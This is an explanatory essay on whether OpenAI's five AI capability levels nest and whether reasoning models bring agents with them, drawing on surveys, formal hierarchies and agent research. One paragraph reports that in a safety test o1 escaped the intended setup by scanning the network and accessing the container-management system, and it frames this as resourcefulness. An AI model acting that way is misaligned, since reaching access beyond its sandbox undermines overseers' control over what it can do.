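# Do AI capabilities come in nested levels, and does human-level reasoning already imply agents and organisations?

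## The five levels and the dispute about their order

In July 2024 OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, introduced a five-level scale for tracking progress in artificial intelligence (AI). Level 1 is a chatbot, level 2 a "reasoner", level 3 an agent, level 4 an innovator, and level 5 a system that does the work of a whole organisation. The top of the scale was supposed to be near artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that does most work better than people do. The numbering suggests that a system at level 4 can also do everything at levels 1 to 3. Critics disputed this within days. One argued that the five levels describe separate abilities that could arrive in any order. Others replied that several of them are the same ability under different names.

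The disagreement matters for forecasting AI. If good reasoning implies agency, a model that passes very hard exams is a sign that systems able to act for days at a time are close. If the two abilities are separate, passing those exams is much weaker evidence of this.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI's leaders presented the scale to employees at an all-hands meeting on 9 July 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed it to the press. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*. Executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and about to reach level 2, and they demonstrated a research project built on GPT-4 that they thought showed something like human reasoning. Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that defines each level in one line, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* listed all the definitions. These definitions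 differ in places from Bloomberg's longer descriptions.

| Level | OpenAI's one-line definition | Bloomberg's longer description |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | AI that can converse with people, as systems in 2024 already could |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf |
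| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | The same |

The right-hand column is much more demanding. A ten-line script that sends a reminder every Monday is, taken literally, a system that can take actions, but it cannot handle a user's affairs for several days. A chatbot that suggests forty names for a new gadget has arguably aided in invention, though it has not invented anything. So two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about its level because one is using the short wording and the other the long one.

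The phrase about having no tools limits the comparison to what a well-educated person can do by thinking alone, without a search engine or a computer for calculations. Human-level reasoning in this sense means solving problems as well as a skilled person when all the needed information is supplied. It does not include finding that information or acting on the answer.

None of the five definitions refers to any of the others. For example, the definition of an agent does not mention reasoning like someone with a doctorate, and the definition of an organisation does not mention inventing things. Only the numbering and the word "level" suggest that each level contains the one below. OpenAI also treated the scheme as provisional. Its executives planned to collect feedback and perhaps revise it, and the company called it "a work in progress" in a post on X on 23 July 2024, quoted in Fanatical Futurist's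 *AI and intelligence* (2024).

Journalists noticed other gaps. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the scale doesn't mention AGI, so outsiders couldn't tell whether level 4, level 5 or some unannounced level 6 would count as reaching it. She also thought it quite possible that OpenAI would skip a level or two rather than climb steadily. Axios observed that neither this scale nor Google DeepMind's rival five-level scale mentions AI acting on its own initiative.

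### The basic terms, with one trip to book

Suppose a traveller has to get from Leeds to Lisbon for a meeting on Thursday afternoon, and wants to spend less than £400.

A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. If the traveller asks a plain language model for help, it immediately writes a sensible-looking itinerary, but some of the flight times may be out of date or made up.

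A *reasoning model* is a language model with further training in working through a problem before it answers. OpenAI released its first, o1 (code-named "Strawberry"), as a preview in September 2024. According to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry*, o1 can plan how to approach a query and explore several approaches before answering. If the traveller pastes in a list of fares, train times and hotel prices, a reasoning model can work out the cheapest combination that gets to Lisbon on time. If it does this as well as a good travel clerk with the same list, that is human-level reasoning, at least about travel. But the model produces only text, so the traveller still has no ticket.

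*Tool use* closes part of that gap. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as a flight search for a certain date. Ordinary software then runs the search and returns the results to the model as text. According to OpenAI's *introducing o3 and o4 mini*, the company trained two of o1's successors to decide when and how to use tools.

The software around the model is the *harness* (also called a scaffold). It runs the model's requests, keeps a record of the steps, and calls the model again after each result until the job is finished. For the Lisbon trip, the harness would include a web browser and some way of paying.

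An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions and responding to their results. Responding to results is what separates it from a script. If the cheap flight sells out while the agent is filling in the payment form, the agent can search again, find a seat on Wednesday evening, add a night in a hotel, and check that the new total is still under £400. Whether it then pays or stops to ask the traveller depends on its *autonomy*, the extent to which it is set up to work without a person's involvement. Autonomy is partly a design choice, because the same agent could do either, depending on a setting in the harness.

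Finally, a *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A reasoning benchmark might give the model the fares and mark its answer right or wrong. An agent benchmark might provide a mock booking site and check which ticket, if any, the system booked.

A score on the second sort of benchmark depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can matter enormously. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard set-up, which discards the model's reasoning after every move, and 99.9 per cent on a set-up that keeps it. So it is a little misleading to ask whether a model has reached level 3 without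 saying what software surrounds it.

### Altman's claim, and OpenAI's later measures

About a week after the release of o1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at a T-Mobile event that the model took OpenAI from the first level to the beginning of the second. Axios quotes him as saying that this step had taken a while, but that he was excited about level 2 because it "enables level three relatively quickly". *ChatGPT is upgrading itself*, published by Tom's Guide, also reports him saying at the event that models that work through a problem before presenting a solution will allow the development of agents.

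Altman's claim is weaker than it may look. "Enables" allows for a lot of further work on tools and harnesses, and perhaps on training, and "relatively quickly" is a guess about how long that work will take. He did not say that a reasoner is an agent, or that it becomes one unaided. He was also a chief executive forecasting his own products at a business partner's event, and his claim probably deserves the weight normally given to such forecasts.

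OpenAI's own safety tests provided at least a hint in its favour. Testers asked o1 to exploit a weakness in software running in a cloud container, which is a sealed-off compartment on a larger computer. When the container stopped running, o1 scanned the network, gained access to the system that managed the containers, and got what it needed that way. It found a way round an obstacle, as the travel agent does when the flight sells out. However, o1 could scan a network only because the testers had connected it to one, so it was already a reasoning model inside a harness. And one resourceful episode in a security test doesn't show that a model can work dependably for several days.

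By late 2026 OpenAI was describing its progress in other terms, using dated goals and a single measure, perplexity. In September the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026 that does not mention the five levels.

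The intern resembles a level 3 agent in that some of its tasks would take a skilled researcher "a few days", but that is a measure of human working time, whereas the 2024 description was about how long the system itself keeps going. A system could finish three days of human work in an afternoon, or run for a week and accomplish very little.

Perplexity restores a kind of ordering. OpenAI's chief scientist makes the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the milestones from his essay. On the logarithm of perplexity, fluent conversation came at about 0.99, productive step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91, and major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. Conversation precedes reasoning, as on the old scale. However, Pachocki drew up the list after the fact. He stresses that nobody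 could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and he does not know what the next ones will be. The order in which abilities appeared is not by itself a reason to think that the later ones depend on the earlier ones.

### Separate abilities, or the same one twice

The main objection to the scale is older than Altman's remark. On 15 July 2024, four days after Bloomberg's report, David Manheim (2024) published *Misnaming and Other Issues with OpenAI's "Human Level" Superintelligence Hierarchy* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers in AI safety. He objected partly to the name, because he thought "human-level" was the wrong label for machines that would, even at level 2, be much faster than any person and remember far more.

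Manheim argued that the five levels describe different applications or outcomes of AI, and that OpenAI had given no reason to expect them in the listed order. Many people act competently in the world without being able to solve the problems that someone with a doctorate can solve, and many organisations run grocery stores, taxi companies or factories without any members who have doctorates. Developers were already building agents meant to work for days, and he thought it was unclear whether those would succeed before or after AI could innovate. He wrote that GPT-5, then unreleased, might turn out to be an agent without doctoral-level reasoning, an innovator that could not work independently, or an organisation that could not innovate. He suspected that the levels were mostly marketing, though he was relying on a second-hand report and acknowledged that OpenAI's full system might address his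 objections.

Nobody on the grocery store's staff has a doctorate, so the example counts against the idea that an organisation needs level 2 as OpenAI defined it, with doctorate-level reasoning. It does not show that an organisation could do without simpler reasoning, because the staff can all hold a conversation, add up a till, and work out what to do when the milk delivery fails to arrive.

Two commenters on the post shared Manheim's doubts about the order, but for a nearly opposite reason. One thought levels 3 and 5 were so closely linked that it would be surprising to see either alone. This commenter argued that language models already have superhuman speed and recall, so as soon as one can carry out long tasks, it will be a superhuman agent. The same commenter saw a looser link between reasoning and innovation. The other commenter held that some of the levels are not distinct. Coordinating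 many copies of oneself looks like much the same ability as acting well as one agent, at least past some threshold of self-sufficiency, and reasoning about unfamiliar problems may itself require acting like an agent.

Manheim and the commenters agree that the staircase is a poor picture, and for a forecaster that agreement is not worth much. If he is right, a superb reasoner may remain a hopeless agent for years. If they are right, the agent could arrive with the reasoner, and the organisation soon after. It helps to split the dispute into two questions, because an answer to one of them does not settle the other:

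- Does a higher level *require* the lower ones?
- Does a lower level *suffice* for the higher ones?

Good reasoning might be necessary for an agent without being enough to make one. On the staircase view, every level requires the one below it, and Manheim's shops and taxi firms are evidence that at least one level does not. The commenters largely make a claim about sufficiency, that a good enough agent would already be, or very nearly be, an organisation. Altman's remark falls in between, since on his account level 2 makes level 3 easier to build but somebody still has to build it.

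The answers also need not be the same at every level. Inventing something might require reasoning but not several days of independent action, while running an organisation might require the independent action but not the reasoning. Answers to the two questions also support inferences in different directions. If agents require reasoning, we can infer from a working agent that it reasons well. Forecasters usually want to infer from existing reasoners that agents will follow, which requires reasoning to be sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for an agent.

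## What it would mean for levels to be nested

Levels are nested when any system at a higher level also has the abilities of every lower level. Even if the levels were perfectly nested, a forecaster could not infer from a model's excellent exam results that agents are coming, because nesting only specifies what the higher levels require. If having the level 2 abilities also meant having the level 3 abilities, the two levels would be the same.

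### Four readings of "reasoning implies agency"

"Implies" has at least four meanings in this dispute, and different evidence would refute each of them.

The strictest kind of nesting is *entailment*, where having one ability guarantees having another because of what the two words mean. Being a bachelor entails being unmarried, and we don't need evidence about actual bachelors to know this. If reasoning entails agency, a reasoner that cannot act is a contradiction. A coherent description of such a system is enough to refute the claim, even if nobody has built one.

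One ability is a *prerequisite* for another if a system can't have the second without the first, though the first may not be enough on its own. On the staircase picture, reasoning is a prerequisite for agency. One real agent that reasons badly would refute this, but an imaginary one wouldn't, because the claim is about what engineers can build. The claim also has to specify how much reasoning agency requires, as Manheim's grocery store example showed. If levels are nested in this sense, we can infer that a system that reasons is an agent only if agency is a prerequisite for reasoning. One commenter on Manheim's post suggested that it might be for unfamiliar problems.

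*Sufficiency with cheap additions* is the reading closest to Altman's remark about level 2 enabling level 3. On this reading, a system that reasons well becomes an agent given a few inexpensive additions, such as a harness, a browser and perhaps a short round of extra training. Whoever makes this claim should fix the budget in advance, because otherwise they can answer every failure by proposing one more component. A strong reasoner that still fails at long tasks after competent engineers have spent that budget would refute the claim.

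The loosest reading is *regular co-occurrence*, or a regular order in time. Systems that reason well mostly act well too, or agents tend to appear a year or two after reasoners. Refuting this statistical claim would take many exceptions or a change in the trend, such as reasoning scores rising for years while scores on long tasks stayed flat.

Evidence that levels are nested in a weak sense does not establish that they are nested in a stronger one. Nearly every British twelve-year-old who can do long division can also read, and most of them learned to read first. But the definition of long division doesn't include reading, a patient tutor could teach division to a child who can't read, and no child learns to divide just by learning to read. Children usually learn the skills in that order because schools teach both and start with reading. AI developers could produce the same pattern by working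 on reasoners before agents.

If every good agent were also a good reasoner, that would support the prerequisite reading but leave open whether reasoning is sufficient for agency. If engineers showed they could turn a reasoner into an agent with a week's work on the harness, that would support sufficiency with small additions, at least for that model. It would also count against entailment, because if reasoning guaranteed agency by definition, the engineers would have had nothing to add.

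### A hierarchy that provably nests

Computer science has a hierarchy whose levels are provably nested. Noam Chomsky set it out in the 1950s for formal languages, which are sets of strings of symbols. Each class of languages corresponds to a kind of machine that can recognise them. Regular languages need only a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Context-free languages need a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, a pile of symbols that it can add to or remove from only at the top. The next two levels up are the context-sensitive languages, which need memory in proportion to the length of the string, and the recursively enumerable languages, which need the unlimited memory of a Turing machine.

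A pushdown automaton can do anything a finite automaton can, because it can leave its stack alone. It can also check whether a string consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, which no finite automaton can do. It puts a counter on its stack for each *a*, takes one off for each *b*, and accepts the string if the stack is empty at the end. If a finite automaton has ten states, then among the strings of one to eleven *a*s, at least two must leave it in the same state, say those with four and nine. From then on it treats them identically, so if it correctly accepts four *a*s followed by four *b*s, it also wrongly accepts nine *a*s followed by four *b*s. The same argument works for any fixed number of states.

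The containment holds because every pushdown automaton contains a finite automaton, but the lower level doesn't imply the higher one. However many states a finite automaton has, there are some languages it can't recognise unless someone adds a stack. A stack is a small addition, so the lower level is sufficient for the higher one with a small addition, but doesn't entail it. Someone could consistently hold that a reasoner likewise needs only a small addition to become an agent, but that being a reasoner doesn't entail being an agent.

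### OpenAI's wording, and definitions that do nest

OpenAI's definitions have no such construction, since level 2 is about solving problems without tools and level 3 is about taking actions. A machine in a locked room that received problems under the door and returned correct answers would meet the definition of a reasoner without doing anything on anyone's behalf. Because this description is coherent, the wording of level 2 does not entail level 3.

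If producing an answer counted as an action, every chatbot would be an agent. All level 1 systems would then already be at level 3, and the word "agent" would no longer distinguish one system from another. Level 3 does not entail the lower levels either. A driverless taxi takes actions, but its driving software need not be able to hold a conversation or solve doctorate-level problems.

The locked room example shows only that OpenAI could have a reasoner without an agent, not how hard it would be to turn that reasoner into an agent. The prerequisite and sufficiency readings are about what engineers can build, so examining the wording can't settle whether they are true.

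The simplest way to define levels that nest is to measure increasing amounts of one quantity. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues grade performance this way in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). A "competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On a given set of tasks, any expert system is therefore also competent. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) similarly treats OpenAI's levels as a measure of how complex a task a system can manage, and adds that a level 5 system could still be a tool with no persistent identity. OpenAI's levels would nest if they measured only task complexity, but conversing, acting and inventing are different kinds of activity, and OpenAI did not define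 them as increasing amounts of any one quantity.

Another way is to require every ability at every level. Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, divides tasks into families such as reasoning and tool use, and scores a system in each family by its worst result on that family's tests. To reach a level, the system must meet that level's threshold in all the families at once:

*F*<sub>*f*</sub> ≥ θ<sub>*f*,ℓ</sub> for every family *f*,

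where *F*<sub>*f*</sub> is the system's score in family *f* and θ<sub>*f*,ℓ</sub> is the threshold for that family at level ℓ. Provided the thresholds rise from level to level, anything that passes level 2 must pass level 1.

Levels defined this way nest perfectly, but a system's level leaves out much of the information in its scores. Suppose level 1 requires 0.3 in each of reasoning, planning and tool use. A system that scores 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2 falls below level 1 because of its tool use, while one that scores 0.35 on all three reaches it. A forecaster who knows only the levels cannot tell that the lower-level system is much better at reasoning and only has to improve its tool use to reach level 1. Chojecki himself treats the full list of scores as primary and the level as a summary.

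### Guttman's test for cumulative abilities

We can use data to check whether abilities happen to be cumulative, however they are defined. In the 1940s the social scientist Louis Guttman gave psychologists a method for testing whether a set of test items forms a single ladder. Items ordered from easiest to hardest form a Guttman scale if anyone who passes an item also passes all the easier ones. We can then tell from the number of items a person passed exactly which ones they were. For example, if five sums form a Guttman scale, a child who gets three right must have got the three easiest right.

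With five levels, each passed or failed, there are 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible patterns. Only six fit the scale: failing everything, passing level 1 alone, passing levels 1 and 2, and so on up to passing all five. In each of the other 26, a system passes one level but fails a lower one, such as an innovator that can't act.

The table below applies the method to six kinds of system, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The marks are rough judgements based on OpenAI's short definitions, meant to show how the arithmetic works.

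| System | Chatbot | Reasoner | Agent | Innovator | Organisation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model without tools | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning model in a harness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Research agent that finds new designs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Driverless taxi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predictor of protein structures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

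To count the errors in a row, compare it with the row that fits the scale and has the same number of passes. The taxi has one pass, so on a perfect scale it would be a chatbot and nothing else. It fails where the scale predicts a pass and passes where the scale predicts a fail, which makes two errors. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of cells that the scale predicts correctly:

1 − (errors ÷ cells) = 1 − 4/30 ≈ 0.87.

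By convention a set of items needs at least 0.90 to count as a scale, so these narrowly fail, but that result is not very robust. Removing the protein predictor raises the coefficient to 1 − 2/25 = 0.92, which passes, and removing the taxi as well raises it to 1. Some statisticians also count errors more leniently, as the fewest cells that would have to change to reach *any* permitted pattern. This gives only one error each for the taxi and the predictor, and a coefficient of 0.93 for the full table. The coefficient also makes the scale look better than it is, because guessing the more common result in each column, without any notion of levels, would get 20 of the 30 cells right.

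So the answer depends heavily on which systems the table includes. If it includes only products built on language models, OpenAI's order seems to fit very well. Limiting the table this way may be reasonable for someone forecasting only those products, but it partly assumes the conclusion, because developers built the later products from the earlier ones. They trained a chatbot to reason and put it in a harness, and it kept its earlier abilities.

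A perfect fit would therefore show that the abilities come in an order, but not that the higher ones need the lower ones, since a habit of building them in that order would produce the same table. It could never show entailment, which depends on what the terms mean. It also wouldn't show whether reasoning is enough for agency. The tool-less reasoning model, which passes levels 1 and 2 and fails the rest, has one of the six permitted patterns. If reasoning implied agency, no model could have this pattern, yet a table full of such models could still score 1.

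### Frameworks that keep the dimensions apart

The taxi and the protein predictor don't fit the ladder because each is very strong in one respect but has no ability in others. Several research groups have dealt with this by recording each respect separately.

In the DeepMind framework, Morris and colleagues grade each system's performance and also class it as narrow or general. AlphaFold, DeepMind's predictor of protein structures, is superhuman but narrow. ChatGPT, as of September 2023, was general but only "emerging", the lowest grade of AI performance. Autonomy has a separate scale with six levels, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Axios' complaint that DeepMind's scale leaves out AI acting on its own initiative is fair as a criticism of the performance grades, but Axios overlooks the autonomy scale.

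Morris and colleagues think that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy without determining them. They expect fully autonomous agents to become likely only with virtuoso general AI or better. They add that the upper levels of autonomy may work well only if a system knows when to ask a person for help and can model what other people think. In terms of the four readings, they claim prerequisites and co-occurrence but deny sufficiency, because a developer could choose to give a very capable system little autonomy. Their predictions about which capability level unlocks each level of autonomy date from 2023 and were not based on measurements.

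Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. Their five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They illustrate the first three roles with one agent, with a fixed model, tools and computer, that is asked to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy. An operator plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries. A collaborator edits a plan the agent has drafted, and the two split the tasks. A consultant gives advice when the agent asks for it, and the agent does the planning and the work. The system's abilities are the same in all three cases.

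Their example of the opposite combination is an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision. It has high autonomy and very little scope to act. This is a convincing argument that a system's autonomy can't be inferred from its abilities, but it doesn't show that the ability to see a long task through is separate from the ability to reason. A developer can change a setting to let a system work unsupervised for a week, but that doesn't make the system able to complete a week-long task.

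DeepMind's newer framework is more relevant for evidence about abilities. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) draw on research into human cognition to list ten faculties. Reasoning means drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles. Executive functions are a separate faculty that covers planning, holding back impulses, and switching between ways of thinking in pursuit of a goal. The researchers propose testing a system on each faculty, comparing it with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, and publishing a profile instead of a single level. They also hypothesise that a serious weakness in any one faculty will leave a system unable to do some things that most people can do.

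An exam in logic doesn't test everything on this list that an agent needs. However, the list comes from studies of humans, and Burnell and colleagues say that some of it may not matter for machines. They also count problem solving as a composite faculty that draws on several others. OpenAI defines level 2 as human-level problem-solving, so a system that truly reached it might already have some of the planning ability an agent needs. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, so a profile doesn't describe the model alone. They accept the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence depends on its harness.

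In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) apply this kind of profile to real systems. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy covers how much a system can affect its surroundings and how consequential those surroundings are. They think generality comes in degrees, rather than just as narrow or general. Their four examples are DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, the plain chatbot ChatGPT-3.5, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and a Waymo driverless taxi.

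| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The dimensions alone do not give a single ranking of these four systems. Claude equals or beats both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and Waymo beats AlphaGo on every dimension, but the other three pairs can't be ranked this way. For instance, Waymo is ahead of Claude on autonomy and efficacy but behind it on generality. Ranking all four would require deciding how much driving across a city is worth compared with translating, giving advice and writing code.

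The researchers graded by judgement, and others might grade a few items differently. Separate dimensions can affect each other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect that adding advanced reasoning to a model may considerably raise its autonomy and the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and that memory raises goal complexity too. So one can keep the dimensions separate and still hold that better reasoning is a good route to better agents.

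Researchers and AI companies don't agree on what the dimensions of agency are. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, use five, including learning and what they call temporal coherence, which means staying consistent over time in memory, context and intent. They note that OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently, while Anthropic defines them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Someone who claims that reasoning implies agency has to say which of these it implies. It looks much easier to get a good reasoner to direct its own use of tools than to stay consistent for a week.

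### What nesting does to a forecast

*Keep the Future Human* (2023) attributes the transformative power of AGI, and its risks, to the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which so far only people have. Suppose a forecaster gives each of these three a probability of 0.7 by some date. The probability of having all three by then depends on whether they are one ability or several.

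Suppose three abilities each have a 0.7 chance of being present. If they are always present or missing together, the chance of having all three is 0.7. If they are independent, it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Without any assumption about how they are related, it could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7. It can't exceed 0.7 because having all three can't be more likely than having any one of them. It is lowest when no two are ever missing together. Each has a 0.3 chance of being missing, so the chance that one is missing is then 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.9, which leaves 0.1 for all three being present.

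Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each ability and still differ by a factor of seven on the probability of all of them together. That probability probably lies between 0.343 and 0.7, since money and computing power tend to help all the abilities at once. A figure below 0.343 would require a trade-off, such as laboratories neglecting autonomy to improve intelligence.

If the levels are nested, so that level 3 requires level 2 and level 2 requires level 1, then the chance of having all three is the chance of level 3. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for the three levels, that chance is 0.5, whereas it would be 0.315 if the levels were independent. Nesting also means that a higher level can't be more probable by a given date than a lower one, so a forecast that makes agents more likely than reasoners by 2030 is inconsistent with nesting.

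The answers in a large survey of AI researchers seem to fail a check of this kind. The research group AI Impacts has for years asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is reached when AI can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations seem to consist of tasks, so machines that are better and cheaper at every task could presumably take over every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

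Surveyed researchers expect full automation of labour to come decades after machines can outperform people at every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 collectively gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. The corresponding year for full automation of labour was 2116, as Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. The next edition came out in September 2026, and a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives its dates as 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations. Both dates have moved closer and the gap has narrowed from 69 years to 56, but that is still a large gap between two milestones that are nearly the same.

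These dates deserve some caution as forecasts. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024, only three months after OpenAI released the preview of o1. About 10 per cent of the researchers it contacted responded, and the analysis includes 1,580 of them. AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. But none of this explains the gap, which appears in both editions of the survey.

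According to Portfolio, the authors don't know why the gap between the two dates is so large, but think that differences in definition and in how they asked the questions may account for part of it. Two other explanations seem plausible. "Every task" is an extreme condition, and people may answer with typical tasks in mind, which would make the first date too early. Or they may think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A machine might be better than a head teacher at each of timetabling, budgeting and writing to parents, and still be unable to run the school. Respondents who think this way doubt that a full set of separate abilities makes a worker, much as Manheim doubts that OpenAI's levels form a staircase. We can't determine from the two published dates which of these explanations is right.

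Aguilera Briones argues that rival definitions of AGI measure different quantities rather than giving competing estimates of the same one. That would fit the survey gap if respondents had two different things in mind, but not if they were merely reacting to the phrasing. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead pools the answers about tasks and occupations into a single estimate, partly because earlier publications had kept the two results separate, which left room for selective interpretation. It found that other people had reported the task dates far more widely than the much later dates for occupations.

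## The argument that general reasoning brings agency with it

People who expect agents to follow quickly from reasoners, as Altman did, usually rely on something like this argument:

1. Choosing what to do next is itself a problem, with better and worse answers.
2. A human-level reasoner can solve problems of this kind in any field.
3. If software carries out each answer and reports the result back to the reasoner, the two together are an agent.
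4. The tools, memory and permissions this takes are cheap to add.

So anyone who has a human-level reasoner can cheaply have an agent.

For the trip to Lisbon, "which of these fares is cheapest?" and "the cheap flight has just sold out, so what now?" are both questions (premise 1). A model that can answer the first can presumably answer the second (premise 2). The harness acts on each answer and pastes the airline's response into the model's next input (premise 3), and a browser and a payment card don't cost much (premise 4).

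### The loop, worked through on one question

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced an early and influential version of this loop in *ReAct*. The name is short for reasoning and acting, which researchers had until then mostly studied separately. For its main tests, the team used PaLM-540B, a large Google language model, without further training. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and connected the model to a simple Wikipedia tool with three commands: *search* returned the first five sentences of a page, *lookup* returned the next sentence containing a given phrase, and *finish* submitted an answer.

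One of the examples, which the researchers wrote by hand to show the model the format, asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) It goes like this:

1. The first thought is a plan: search for the Colorado orogeny, find out where its eastern sector goes, then find the elevation of that area. The search returns a general description of the orogeny.
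2. The description doesn't mention an eastern sector, so the next action is to look up that phrase. The tool returns a sentence saying that the sector extends into the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" returns a page saying that the name refers to two distinct regions.
4. The next thought picks the American region, and a search for that page gives a rise from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
5. The last thought notes that this answers the question, and the last action hands it in.

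When PaLM was given a new question, it wrote the thoughts and commands itself, and the harness supplied the results. The loop matters in the fourth step of the example because someone writing out all the searches in advance would probably not have known that "High Plains" was ambiguous.

Yao and colleagues describe this in terms of actions. If *A* is the set of things the system can do to its surroundings and *L* is the set of all possible pieces of language, then ReAct lets the model choose from

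*Â* = *A* ∪ *L*.

A thought is an action from *L*. It changes nothing outside the model's text and returns no result, but it stays in that text and so affects what the model does later.

To find out what each half contributed, the researchers removed the thoughts from their examples to get an acting-only version, and the actions to get a reasoning-only version. They used two sets of factual questions, HotpotQA and Fever, and two interactive tests, ALFWorld (a text game about household chores) and WebShop (a mock online shop with over a million products).

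| Version | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% | – | – |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| Both | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts, but even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48 per cent, beat the best acting-only prompt, so adding reasoning seemed to improve acting a lot. Adding actions to reasoning helped on Fever but not on HotpotQA, where reasoning alone did slightly better. The loop had produced an agent, but not a very good one. In the mock shop it did worse than human experts, who bought the right product 59.6 per cent of the time.

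The model saw only two worked examples of each type of household chore, whereas an earlier system that scored 37 per cent had learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations of each type.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, not from alternating thoughts with actions or from what the thoughts contained. Small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. If that is right, ReAct is poor evidence that good reasoning makes good agents. The method would also take more work than it seemed to, since somebody has to write suitable examples for each new kind of task. But these were tests of prompting, and developers have since moved on to training, as OpenAI did with o3.

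### Why supporters expect the step to be short

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the best-known defence of premise 4 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks models gain many abilities in training that they can't use because they are "hobbled" in obvious ways. A person who had to answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that came to mind would do badly too. "Unhobbling" means removing these handicaps, for instance by letting a model write out its steps, giving it tools, or training it to follow instructions. Unhobbling often takes only a fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

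His figures come from a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-4's base model completed 5 per cent of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released completed 20 per cent. Better training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40 per cent with the same underlying model.

Aschenbrenner thought three more changes would turn a chatbot into something like a remote colleague. The model would need the background knowledge that a new employee picks up, the ability to use a computer as a person does, and the ability to think productively for much longer. He estimated that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (pieces of words) a minute, so the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently equalled a few minutes of thought, and millions would equal months. He suspected that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) might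 teach a model to plan, search and correct its own errors over that length of time.

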